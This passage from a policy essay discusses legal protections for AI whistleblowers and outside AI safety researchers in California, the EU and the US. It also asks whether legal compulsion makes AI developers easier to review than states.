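Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports that internet freedom advocates say legislators weakened the bill until it no longer protected whistleblowers effectively. The criticism is fair about who qualifies, but the protection itself is reasonably strong. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on their response. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group.

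The EU's Whistleblowing Directive is much broader. Koivula and Koch's guide to it lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff among the people it protects. The directive also puts the burden of proof on the employer, and since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. People can report inside the company or to a public authority, and can go public if, for example, the authority fails to respond in time or there is imminent danger. An evaluator does not clearly fit any of these channels, but an embedded evaluator might count as a contractor and so be protected when reporting a breach to the authorities.

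European whistleblower protection has two gaps that matter for frontier developers. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, explains that the protection requires a contract under EU law, which most staff in Californian offices probably lack. Koivula and Koch add that it may not cover risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, and embedded evaluators spend much of their time on those risks.

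Anonymity can partly make up for this. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a provider send documents to the AI Office and answer its questions without giving a name. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office should normally report on its follow-up within three months. An American engineer could use the tool, but might have no European protection if their employer identified them.

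The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, which could include some embedded evaluators. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

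### Protection for outside researchers

International weapons inspectors usually have legal immunities under a treaty or an agreement with the host state. Researchers who test an AI product without an invitation have no comparable protection. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these researchers risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

In the United States, one legal threat to AI safety researchers comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety research but indicated that some common techniques might not violate section 1201 anyway. Researchers can cite this if a company threatens them, but it doesn't guarantee them protection.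 Other techniques may breach section 1201 or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, has since drafted a safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action) for AI research. The department's policy restrains federal prosecutors but does not stop companies from suing. The safe harbour protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, and those that do not want outside testing can decline.

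The law may still change. Petitions for the next round of copyright exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and Latvia was consulting that month on a legal safe harbour for security researchers (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

### Does compulsion make firms easier to review?

Governments can compel a company through legislation, and in June 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models almost immediately. States are harder to compel. Iraq accepted unrestricted inspections only after losing a war, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites for more than a year.

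But the June action came from a government rather than an evaluator with a mandate, and its legal basis was disputed. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a legal technology firm sued and that members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation. The Commerce Department dropped the controls but kept the right to reconsider. A developer can't easily prepare for a review like that, and others learn little from it about which findings would get their own models withdrawn.

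Regulators with clearer powers may be slow to use them. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the EU's AI Office can now demand information and access but still describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step. This is sensible up to a point, because a company that expects a fair hearing may explain things that a formal demand would miss.

Legal compulsion makes it easier to obtain a firm's files and punish a refusal, provided a government has passed the necessary law and is willing to enforce it. A small developer without powerful allies is probably easier to review than a state. But a developer that supplies its own country's armed forces may be nearly as hard for foreign officials to review as the state itself, because any serious demand could become a dispute between governments. Under proposals to certify states instead of firms, other countries would put pressure on the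 developer's home government, and would then need that government's consent.
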